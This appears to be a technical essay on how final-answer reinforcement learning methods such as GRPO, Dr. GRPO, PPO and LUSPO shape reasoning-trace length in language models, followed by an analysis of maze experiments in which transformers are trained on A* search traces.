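| hard | 20% | 60% | −40 | strongly toward continuing |
| easy | 90% | 92% | −2 | weakly toward continuing |
| already settled | 92% | 92% | 0 | none |
| unsolvable | 0% | 0% | 0 | none |
| spoiled by second thoughts | 90% | 80% | +10 | toward stopping |

Training on the final answer thus encourages a model to keep reasoning when this helps it answer correctly and discourages it from continuing when this hurts, but doesn't discourage extra tokens that make no difference. The reward therefore trains the model to use tokens where they help, which is half of allocating them well and already more than the critics' argument implies.

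A reward for the final answer doesn't teach the model to save tokens where they add little or nothing. The model has no incentive to stop early on the settled problem or the unsolvable one, and on the easy one it has a slight incentive to write 7,000 more tokens to gain 2 points of accuracy. The earlier penalty of 0.00001 per token would reverse the incentive on the easy problem and give the model a reason to stop early on the other two.

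Even where stopping would help, the training signal can be weak. Training adjusts a raw score that the network converts into the probability h, so the rate above is multiplied by h × (1 − h). Where the model ends its trace only once in a thousand attempts, that factor is about 0.001.

The formula also has a problem, which Salla and Stepputtis point out. "If it continues" refers to how the model continues now, which may be far from the best way. Suppose that on the hard problem the model currently rambles after 1,000 tokens and is right 15% of the time, although a careful continuation would be right 60% of the time. Stopping is right 20% of the time, so training pushes the model to stop, and it gets less practice at the longer traces it needs to improve.

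The effect of reinforcement learning on the trace therefore depends on what the model can do before training. Hanna and Corrado (2025) reach the same conclusion in a different way in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They define thinking as actions that earn no reward and change nothing outside the agent. They prove that an agent improving its behavior will choose such an action only if its existing behavior does better from the internal state the action leads to than from its current one.

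To test whether language models meet this condition, Hanna and Corrado had eleven models add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out in the prompt. The partial sums raised accuracy from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7b. But Hanna and Corrado supplied the correct partial sums, which left the model a single addition to do. The result shows that a good trace helps a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about whether these models would write one.

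In their theory, the agent also discounts later rewards, by 10% per step in the main illustration, so it stops thinking when another step would add less reward than the delay takes away. In that illustration, the agent has to walk along a row of ten positions to a goal. After one round of learning, it thinks before acting wherever its default behavior is bad. After four rounds, it does so only when far from the goal, and after ten it has learned the right moves and no longer thinks. A transformer of fixed depth can't always reach that last stage. The usual analysis of final-answer training for language models has no discount, so the delay from thinking doesn't reduce the reward.

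### The context limit as a cost

Even without a penalty for length or a discount on later rewards, the maximum response length creates some pressure to stop. A response that reaches the maximum before giving its answer receives no reward, so the chance of running out of room lowers the value of continuing. In the experiments of Samineni and colleagues, the maximum was 1,024 tokens.

Suppose the answer is settled and 90% likely to be right. If continuing carries a 1% risk of hitting the limit, the chance of earning the reward falls to 89.1%, a 0.9-point incentive to stop. If the risk is 30%, the chance falls to 63%, and the incentive is 27 points. A model that has used 2,000 tokens of a 32,000-token limit has almost no incentive to stop, so in practice the limit mainly discourages the longest traces. The limit also counts all tokens equally, so it cuts off a hard problem that needs 40,000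 tokens but lets an easy one take 10,000 without penalty.

### Reinforcement learning as filtered fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues in Kambhampati's group question whether this kind of training should be called reinforcement learning. Typically in reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change its environment, and the agent has to learn which actions mattered. In DeepSeek's formulation, the environment is just the text so far, each action adds a token to it, and the only reward comes at the end.

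They argue that this amounts to a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a context, makes one choice and receives one reward. Here the context is the question, and the choice is the entire response.

They then simplify the GRPO formula by dropping a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, ignoring a cap on how far one update can move a token's probability, and using the fact that all tokens in a response share one advantage. Training with the remaining formula raises the probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers it for tokens in incorrect ones. This is fine-tuning on the model's own responses after a checker has sorted them. The simplified method differs from GRPO mainly in how it weights responses. With one correct response in four, GRPO's advantages are +1.73 for the correct one and −0.58 for each of the others, whereas the simplified method weights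 correct and incorrect responses equally.

To test the equivalence, they trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K and Countdown. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and in Countdown the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. These are the accuracies in percent.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
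|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| fine-tuning on correct responses | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| fine-tuning against incorrect responses | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| fine-tuning on both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

Fine-tuning on both kinds of response comes within two points of GRPO on GSM8K. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the scores are 91.5% and 92.1%. The gaps are larger in other tests. GRPO leads by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5B model, but when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH-500, a different set of mathematics problems, filtered fine-tuning scored 49.4% and GRPO 34.0%.

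Even if we accept the equivalence, training can still affect trace length, because selecting traces with correct answers also changes the proportion that are long. Suppose the model writes 100 short traces and 100 long ones for each of the hard and easy problems above. On the hard problem, 20 short and 60 long traces are correct, so 75% of the traces that pass the filter are long. On the easy problem, 90 short and 92 long traces pass, so 50.5% are long. A model that learned to reproduce these proportions would already write long traces more often on the hard problem.

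Ten such rounds would bring it to almost 100% long traces on the hard problem and 55.5% on the easy one. This looks like good allocation, and it comes from a filter that never looks at length. But after 100 rounds the model would write long traces 90% of the time on the easy problem too, because its 2-point benefit compounds. The adaptivity in this example comes from learning faster where the gain is larger, and it fades with enough training. (A real model can't learn each problem separately, so the number of rounds means little.)

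### Whether equal credit is a mistake

In standard reinforcement learning theory, the credit for an action is its return, the sum of all rewards that come after it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that in final-answer training, if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, the return is the same at every token. Equal credit therefore follows from the ordinary method, which answers the complaint that it bypasses the real work of reinforcement learning.

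In the group of four, each of response C's 5,000 tokens gets the full advantage of +1, before any division of the loss by length. It is therefore also misleading to say that the reward is "divided" among the tokens.

The same work still classes this as a failure of credit assignment, since GRPO identifies good responses but not the tokens that made them good. If a model reaches the right answer through one clever step and 4,000 tokens of aimless reasoning, the update reinforces both equally. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes each token's update as a signal from that token's own contribution plus noise from all the other tokens' contributions. In a long trace, the noise can be much larger than the signal.

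Noise of this kind averages out over many samples. If a phrase has no effect on the answer, the model is right just as often with it as without it, so the updates for and against it cancel. A step that helps appears more often in correct responses, so it is reinforced on balance. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) describes GRPO as a "slightly biased" estimator because it computes its advantages from the group itself, but this bias is a much smaller problem than assigning credit at random.

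The number of samples needed to detect a gain depends on its size. For the 40-point gain on the hard problem, the difference reaches twice its standard error with about 10 traces of each length. The 2-point gain on the easy problem requires about 1,600 of each. Samineni and colleagues sampled five responses per question. Training should therefore respond quite reliably to large benefits from longer traces, but it will respond slowly to small benefits, and equally slowly when extra tokens do a little harm.

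Some methods reduce the noise by training a second network to estimate, partway through a response, how likely the response is to succeed. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, usually works this way. In tests by Samineni and colleagues, PPO did no better than GRPO on GSM8K, scoring 81.9% against 82.4% with one 7-billion-parameter model and 91.8% against 92.1% with Qwen3-8B. GSM8K problems are short, however, and the noise should matter more in traces of many thousands of tokens.

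### Efficient traces from the answer alone

In at least one case, a final-answer reward provably leads to traces of the right length. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a transformer with a single simplified layer. Its input lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point of that chain. It writes one point after another, and the trace ends as soon as it names the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is the correct one.

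The best procedure is to follow the links forward, which takes exactly one token per remaining link, but the reward doesn't require this. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct another set of weights with which the model moves backward most of the time and forward only occasionally. The model almost never leaves the correct chain, so it reaches the right end even when the trace is made arbitrarily long. Both solutions earn nearly the maximum reward.

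They prove that training nevertheless finds the efficient one if the model is initially slightly more likely to step forward than backward and a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end of the chain. Training time then grows only polynomially with the length of the chains, and the model learns to step forward almost every time, from any starting point. The length of its trace matches what each problem needs, although training does not penalize length.

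The likely reason is that wandering gives the model more chances to make a mistake. An untrained model sometimes jumps to the other chain, and its answer is then no better than a coin toss. If it has a 1% chance of jumping at each step, it completes ten forward steps without a jump about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps of wandering only 37% of the time. The risk of error at each step therefore acts as an implicit penalty on tokens. The inefficient solution avoids this penalty because it almost never jumps.

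Training fails without easy examples. If every problem starts far from the end, an untrained model nearly always jumps before it gets there, so its reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the model then barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with chain length.

They saw a similar pattern when they trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. They rewarded only the final answer and its format. After training only on problems of complexity 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on a mix of complexities from 1 to 15, and 91.6% when the mix stopped at 10. On a version with a single chain of dependencies, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then computed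 the values forward. That count excludes incorrect solutions, which would probably contain most of the departures from this procedure.

This is a counterexample to the claim that final-answer training gives little reason to expect adaptivity. But it has an important limit as evidence about reasoning models, because the model in the proof doesn't control when it stops. The rules end its trace once it names the last point of a chain. R1, by contrast, can find the answer and go on checking it for thousands of tokens. If the checks rarely change a correct answer, neither the risk of error nor the context limit penalizes the extra tokens much.

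So a final-answer reward can train a model to write more on problems where writing more helps, if the model can already make some use of the extra tokens and its training includes problems it sometimes solves. But the reward doesn't penalize unnecessary tokens. Two models can earn the same reward on every question while one writes ten times as much as the other, and we can't predict from the reward alone which of the two a given training run will produce.

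## Why responses grow longer, or shorter, during training

During R1-Zero's training, its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although its reward had no term for length. Longer traces may have earned more reward. The growth could also have come from the formula that turns rewards into updates, because some common formulas penalize a wrong answer less when it is long.

### Dividing the loss by response length

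GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group. The first average divides each token's weight by the length of its response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this division makes wrong responses longer and may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every response and drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

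The table gives the resulting token weights for the earlier group of four responses, with 5,000 as the constant for Dr. GRPO.

| Response | Tokens | Answer | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | correct | +1/500 = +0.002 | +0.0001 |
| B | 500 | incorrect | −1/500 = −0.002 | −0.0001 |
| C | 5,000 | correct | +1/5,000 = +0.0002 | +0.0001 |
| D | 5,000 | incorrect | −1/5,000 = −0.0002 | −0.0001 |

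Under GRPO, each token of the short correct response gets ten times as much reinforcement as a token of the long correct one. Each token of the long wrong response gets a tenth of the penalty that a token of the short wrong one gets. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones.

In this group, the weights don't change the decision to stop after token 500, because A's effect still cancels B's, and C's still cancels D's. The division matters when the text so far is already some evidence of whether the answer will be right.

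Suppose a trace has gone wrong by token 500 and nothing the model adds will correct it. The advantage is −1 whether the model stops or continues. With a constant divisor, the two effects on the decision to stop cancel on average. GRPO divides by response length, so stopping has a weight of −0.002 while continuing to 5,000 tokens has a weight of only −0.0002, and the update makes stopping less likely. If the trace has already reached the right answer, the signs reverse and the update makes stopping more likely.

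A model trained this way would write its longest responses to the problems it gets wrong. Those are the hard problems if difficulty is measured by the model's own failure rate, so the division could make response length track difficulty even if the extra tokens never corrected an answer.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with a final-answer reward, using both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew as the reward rose under both algorithms. GRPO's responses kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter incorrect responses than GRPO and was about as accurate. GRPO's division by response length should have added tokens to incorrect responses. Removing it should not shorten correct responses, because the division favors brevity in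 those.

Researchers had also seen responses grow under PPO, whose formula does not divide by length. This does not rule out dividing by length as a cause, because Liu and colleagues found that all five popular open-source PPO implementations they checked divided the loss by response length.

### PPO and the penalty for a wrong answer

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give a different account of growth under PPO. PPO's second network, the value network, estimates the reward partway through a response. The advantage of a token is the change in that estimate at the token, plus later changes at a discount:

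advantage of token t = δ(t) + λ δ(t+1) + λ² δ(t+2) + …

Here δ(t) is the change in the estimate at token t. At the last token, δ is the theorem's R, the actual reward minus the final estimate.

Developers often set λ to 0.95. A token 100 places before the end then receives only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of R. The shares of all the tokens in a long response add up to about 20R, because 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and this total is nearly the same however long the response is. Averaging over the T tokens of the response gives the theorem's main term:

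average loss ∝ −R / (T × (1 − λ)).

The theorem also has an error term, which is small if the value estimate changes little from one token to the next. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a wrong answer with R = −0.5 has a loss of 0.5 / (1,000 × 0.05) = 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. A correct answer has a negative loss, which is lower for a shorter response. With λ = 1, the main term for the wrong answer is 0.5 at both lengths. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO with λ below 1 favors longer responses if the reward is negative and shorter ones if it is positive.

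In one experiment, a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained on just four olympiad problems, chosen because it had failed to solve them even after extensive sampling. Every response earned the same reward of −0.5, yet the responses grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. This is strong evidence that responses can lengthen without the model getting better at the problems.

The falling loss is weaker evidence about why responses grow longer. If the loss is roughly proportional to 1/T, it will fall whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause.

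A lower loss on long responses does not by itself train the model to produce them. The responses are already written when the update begins, and the update can only change the probabilities of their tokens. In the example of the trace that had gone wrong by token 500, the loss under Dr. GRPO is ten times larger for the wrong 5,000-token response than for the wrong 500-token response. But the two responses' effects on the decision to stop cancel, so the larger loss does not push the model toward brevity.

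PPO's updates favored longer responses in this run because λ was below 1. If the model stops at a wrong answer, the decision to stop receives all of R. If it continues for another 9,000 tokens and then gives a wrong answer, the discount leaves almost none of R for the decision to continue. The update therefore makes stopping less likely and barely penalizes continuing. With λ = 1, both decisions would receive the same penalty.

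This effect also requires an inaccurate value network. If the network predicted −0.5 on these problems, R would be zero and the pressure would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changing the value network too quickly keeps its estimate between zero and the true value, so R stays negative. If so, they are right about the direction of the pressure, but the size of the loss doesn't explain it well.

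### The objection to Liu and colleagues

Fatemi and colleagues also object to the explanation based on GRPO's division by length. They point out that the sum over tokens grows along with the length that divides it. This is correct for the value of the loss, since at the start of an update, GRPO's loss on a wrong response with an advantage of −1 is 1 at any length.

But the decision to stop after token 500 is a single term in that sum. When the response is ten times as long, this term has a tenth of the weight, and the other terms don't make up for the loss. The objection therefore does not refute the argument about gradients. In their own theorem about two correct responses of different lengths, they use the same division by length to show that GRPO usually reinforces the first token of the shorter response more strongly.

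Another of their theorems is that GRPO's loss falls if the model becomes less likely to stop where a wrong response stopped, or more likely to stop where a correct one did. But in a wrong response of 5,000 tokens, the model also continued at thousands of points, and the same update makes continuing there less likely. The theorem covers only the final token, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

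On problems the model could not solve, PPO lengthened its responses, while GRPO shortened them. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same small model with GRPO on four such olympiad problems, its responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, which left only the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they suggest that short responses incur less of this penalty. Liu and colleagues omit the penalty from their training.

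### Growth that earns reward

Neither mechanism rules out useful growth, since a final-answer reward also makes long traces more common wherever they succeed more often than short ones. The explanations can also work together. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that penalties for wrong answers first lengthen responses, some of the longer responses then happen to be correct, and the reward reinforces those.

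If longer responses grow because they are useful, whether responses grow or shrink should depend on the training problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, found this when training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, with GSPO. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the old and new probabilities of a whole response instead of those of single tokens. Responses shrank when the training data was ViRL39K, a collection of science and mathematics questions with images. They grew when the data also included DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of text-only mathematics problems that require more complex reasoning. Responses also grew on ViRL39K alone when GRPO replaced GSPO.

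| Training problems | Algorithm | Response length | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | none | – | 39.2% |
| ViRL39K | GRPO | grew | 44.0% |
| ViRL39K | GSPO | shrank | 43.6% |
| ViRL39K and DAPO-MATH-17K | GSPO | grew | 43.6% |

Accuracy rose by about the same amount in all three runs, regardless of how response length changed. The benchmarks consist of problems with images, where long written reasoning may matter less than in olympiad mathematics.

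The contrast between datasets fits both useful growth and the explanation based on the length division. A model gets more answers wrong on harder problems, and the division favors longer responses among wrong answers, so harder training data should lengthen responses under that explanation too. Liu, Yin and colleagues themselves note that the division leads to shorter responses when accuracy is high and longer ones when it is low.

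They attribute the difference between the algorithms to what each leaves out of the update. GSPO ignores a response once its probability has moved too far, and with their settings this removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors the shorter ones among them.

Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. Removing that division shortened incorrect responses in the Dr. GRPO experiments, but here it lengthened responses overall. Average length rose from 2,611 tokens under GSPO to 3,940 under LUSPO for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and from 6,757 to 11,014 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. These results are consistent because the division makes correct responses shorter and incorrect ones longer. Removing it therefore shortens responses overall if the effect on incorrect responses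 is larger, and lengthens them if the effect on correct responses is larger.

The longer responses came with higher accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B model scored 14.7% under LUSPO compared with 11.8% under GSPO, and the 30B model scored 83.6% compared with 76.7%. Liu, Yin and colleagues take the faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability. That may be true of these models, but LUSPO also changed how much every response counted in training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the extra tokens.

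Most of these runs also rewarded something besides the final answer. Liu, Yin and colleagues gave half a point for following the required format and deducted up to 0.3 for responses near the maximum length. *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) steadily reduces the reward for a correct response between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens and gives a wrong response zero at any length. This discourages very long correct answers but gives the model no direct reason to shorten wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for meeting more criteria, which favors longer reasoning, with a length penalty, and reports that length stabilized. The length at which responses settle can therefore depend on which rewards and penalties the developer chooses.

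### Better answers at the same length, or less

Models can also improve without writing more. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition problems with a final-answer reward. They used PPO with λ = 1 and gave every token in a batch equal weight, so neither the discount nor the division by length could favor long wrong answers.

On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. The median response had 466 tokens before training and between 433 and 557 afterwards in every reinforcement learning run. Better formatting explains little of the improvement. The share of responses with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while the share with correct solutions in the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%.

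Both accounts based on the update formula would predict this result, but the experiment wasn't designed to test them. Training lasted only 60 rounds and limited responses to 3,072 tokens, so much longer training on harder problems might have produced growth. Fatemi and colleagues warn that λ = 1 makes PPO noisier as responses get longer, so success with responses of a few hundred tokens may not carry over to very long traces.

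Training can raise accuracy while shortening responses. Fatemi and colleagues trained their small distilled model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time on average. Accuracy rose as responses got shorter on all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO. The model had learned to write long traces by imitating R1, so its traces were probably longer than necessary at the start. A final-answer reward can then favor stopping earlier, even on problems the model usually fails.

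They then trained the same model with PPO on eight competition problems and tested it on problems it had not seen. On MATH-500, its average response fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. On the 2024 AIME, length fell from 12,104 to 6,752 and accuracy from 32.5% to 30.0%. Accuracy averaged over four benchmarks rose slightly, but only because accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. On the mathematics benchmarks, responses became much shorter and only slightly less accurate, so most of the dropped tokens had added little, though some had been useful.

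### What a rising length curve can show

When length rises during training, the updates have made longer responses more likely on the measured problems. If accuracy rises too, the added length may be helping, but the curves would look much the same if the model were learning to solve problems while the length division or the discount λ separately lengthened its wrong answers.

The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO is better evidence of useful growth, because it rose with the reward after Liu, Chen and colleagues had removed the division. But a rising reward can partly reflect the model learning to answer in the expected format. They found that R1-Zero's prompt template could severely disrupt the Qwen2.5-Math models before any training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's. When a model starts this way, some of the early improvement only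 restores an ability it already had.

The wording of longer traces is also inconclusive. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training, when the model began to stop and reconsider its work. But Liu, Chen and colleagues found phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" in the responses of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

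The average response can also get shorter while the typical response gets longer. After Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, its average response to a set of open-ended chat prompts fell from 1,444 tokens to 861, while the median rose from 613 to 734. The share of responses that reached the 4,096-token limit fell from 25.6% to 3.2%.

Plotting length separately for correct and incorrect responses to the same problems would be more informative. If dividing by response length causes the growth, it should be concentrated in wrong answers and shrink when developers remove the division. Useful growth should remain after that change and be largest on problems where longer traces succeed more often. Even then, wrong answers could lengthen along with correct ones, because the model continues or stops before its answer is graded.

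DeepSeek's single average of response length for R1-Zero can't separate the two. Accuracy also rose, so some of the growth was plausibly useful, but the average doesn't show how much.

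## Maze experiments: trace length against a known amount of search

In two studies, Kambhampati's group trained models on logs of A* searches through mazes and compared the length of the models' traces with the length of the logs. Palod and colleagues ran the first comparison. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) extended it and added experiments on what the traces contain.

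### How A* searches, and what it writes down

A* finds a shortest path through a grid by exploring the most promising cell first. For each cell it reaches, it stores g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps left to the goal. In these studies, h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps the cells it has found but not yet explored on an open list. At each turn, it takes the cell with the smallest g + h off the list and closes it, then creates an entry for each free neighbor it hasn't reached before. When it closes the goal, it reconstructs the path.

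Each of these operations takes up five tokens in the log: the word "create" or "close", two coordinates, and the values of g and h. The format comes from *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), a Meta study that trained transformers to imitate A\*.

Palod and colleagues give a small example on a grid with no obstacles, where the goal is three cells across and one cell up from the start. A* closes the start, with g = 0 and h = 4, and creates its four neighbors. The two toward the goal have g + h = 1 + 3 = 4, and the two away from it have g + h = 1 + 5 = 6, so A* explores the first pair before the second. By the time it closes the goal, it has closed 8 cells and created 17, for a total of 25 operations, or 125 tokens.

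This count is exact, but it measures the work of only one version of A*. In the example, the 8 cells in the rectangle between start and goal have g + h = 4, and this version closes all of them. A version that broke ties in favor of the cell nearest the goal would close only the 5 cells on a single shortest path.

### The mazes and the model

The grids measure 30 by 30 cells. For training, Palod and colleagues generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which is equally likely to produce any loop-free maze that fits the grid. Each training example consisted of a maze, its A* trace and a shortest path. The model used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, reduced to a vocabulary of 944 tokens and about 380 million parameters. It started from random weights and had never seen ordinary language, so the researchers knew everything it had learned from.

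They tested it on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types. One type again came from Wilson's algorithm. Kruskal's algorithm and randomized depth-first search (DFS) also build mazes without loops, with many short dead ends from Kruskal's and long corridors from DFS. The Drunkard's Walk carves caves with open chambers and looping passages. "Searchformer-style" mazes, named after Lehnert and colleagues' final model, have walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the cells. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a second model on 500,000 mazes of this last type.

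### Trace length on familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues report two correlations between the length of the model's trace and the length of A*'s trace. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two lengths follow a straight line. Spearman's uses only their rank order, so it is 1 if a longer A* trace always goes with a longer model trace.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solved | Pearson | Spearman |
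|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 79.9% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Wilson | Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wilson | all five types | 43.4% | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Searchformer-style | all five types | 44.7% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

In the first row, Pearson's correlation is only 0.40, while Spearman's is 0.98. A few runaway traces would be enough to explain the gap. For example, if the A* traces for 1,000 mazes were spread evenly up to 4,500 tokens, and a model matched A* exactly on 990 mazes but ran to its 32,000-token limit on ten others chosen at random, Pearson's correlation would be about 0.40 and Spearman's about 0.98. The ten outliers are long enough to greatly weaken the linear correlation, but they barely change the ranking.

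On familiar mazes, trace length tracked difficulty very closely. This row does not fit Valmeekam and colleagues' conclusion that trace length is "largely agnostic" to problem complexity.

It describes the second row, but the model solved no mazes there, so all the lengths come from failed attempts. Nothing makes a model stop at the right time once its search has gone wrong. The result shows that trace length stops being informative about the search once the model fails, but not how length varies on unfamiliar mazes that the model can solve.

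The test included such mazes, and the Wilson-trained model solved 83.2% of the Kruskal mazes and 54.0% of the DFS mazes, although it had trained on neither type. Separate length correlations for these two types would be the most informative numbers in the experiment, but both studies report them only for the Wilson and Searchformer-style mazes. The third row combines all five types, and two-fifths of its responses come from the Drunkard and Searchformer-style mazes, none of which the model solved.

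### How easy an open grid is

Palod and colleagues also tested the Wilson-trained model on 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, which they describe as the simplest possible tasks. It solved 5, and on some of the easiest it generated tokens up to the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid path.

A person can solve these grids easily by walking across and then up, but they can be hard for A* because of the ties. The open area measures 22 by 22 cells, and if A* breaks ties as it does in the printed example, it closes every cell in the rectangle between start and goal. That takes roughly 800 tokens for an average pair of positions and about 4,800 from one corner to the opposite one. A Wilson maze on this grid has 449 free cells, so it can require at most 4,485 tokens, enough to close each cell once and create all but the start. By the studies' measure, the open grids therefore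 range from very easy to harder than anything in training, and a sensible model of A* should write long traces on some of them.

The traces that reached the 32,000-token limit, however, were longer than any search would need. A* never closes a cell twice, so even a search of all 900 cells of an empty grid would fit in about 9,000 tokens. The model could not finish these traces, and they are good evidence that a very long trace does not necessarily mean a hard problem.

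### Recall and distance from the training data

Palod and colleagues think the correlation on familiar mazes comes from "approximate recall" of the training data. On their account, trace length reflects how far a problem is from the examples the model has seen and has little to do with how much computation the problem requires. Kambhampati takes a similar view of large reasoning models in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), where he calls what they do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

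Recall in the ordinary sense can't explain the maze model's results. The model saw 500,000 of the more than 10^100 loop-free mazes of this size, so it had no stored trace to fetch for a new one. When it solved a new Wilson maze, 97.7% of its traces were valid from beginning to end. A checking program replayed each trace and rejected it if the model entered a wall, closed a cell that wasn't on the open list, or gave a path that didn't follow from its own search. Passing that check takes hundreds of steps that depend on where the maze's walls are.

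"Recall" might instead mean that the model learned a procedure that works only on mazes like those it trained on, which fits the evidence well. A procedure like that is still adaptive within its range if it writes more when the maze needs more search, so this kind of recall is compatible with adaptive computation as an explanation of the 0.98.

In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues separated the size of the search from the type of maze. They trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on mazes with traces inside and outside that range.

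| Length of A*'s trace, in tokens | Solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| under 1,000 (shorter than in training) | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The sharp drop above 3,500 tokens shows that the model had not learned A* as a general method, as Valmeekam and colleagues argue. However, it did slightly better on the short mazes than on those in its training range. If only distance from the training data mattered, the short mazes should also have been harder, so the amount of search evidently matters as well.

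The studies also don't measure distance from training. They compare mazes that seem close to the training mazes with mazes that seem far from them, and the far ones differ in several ways at once. Searchformer-style mazes contain loops, which were absent from the Wilson-trained model's training data. They also produce shorter prompts, because the prompt lists every wall cell. A Wilson maze always has 451 wall cells, while a Searchformer-style maze has between 270 and 450 and the open grids have 416. The model therefore had to start its trace earlier in the text than it ever had in training. Of the maze types it wasn't trained on, the model could solve the Kruskal and DFS mazes, which have 451 wall cells, as Wilson mazes do.

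Nobody has tested whether prompt length caused the collapse. The second model, which trained on mazes with varying numbers of walls, solved between 19.9% and 62.1% of the mazes of each type. This result is consistent with prompt length being the cause, but also with the model becoming more flexible because it saw loops in training.

### Traces taken from the wrong maze

If the model uses its trace to search, a trace from another maze should be useless. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traces in the training set, so that each maze kept its correct path but got the A* trace of an unrelated maze. A third model learned to give the path with no trace. The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved.

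| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

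The swapped-trace models never wrote a valid trace. Their traces usually began exploring from a cell other than the start or moved straight into a wall. The models still did as well as those with correct traces, and the second swapped model did far better on the caves and Searchformer-style mazes. This advantage remained with different random starting weights (86.8% against 64.9% on Searchformer-style mazes) and with a different shuffle of the traces.

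Lehnert and colleagues said A* traces help because they let a model perform "on-demand computation". That explanation is hard to maintain for these mazes, since the model gained just as much from swapped traces, which record a search of the wrong maze.

This is stronger evidence against the adaptive reading of trace length than the correlations are. Shuffling breaks any connection between a trace's length and its maze, so the swapped models had no examples from which to learn how much to write on a hard maze, yet they performed no worse. The model with correct traces had excellent difficulty tracking on Wilson mazes, but there is no sign that matching length to difficulty made its tokens useful.

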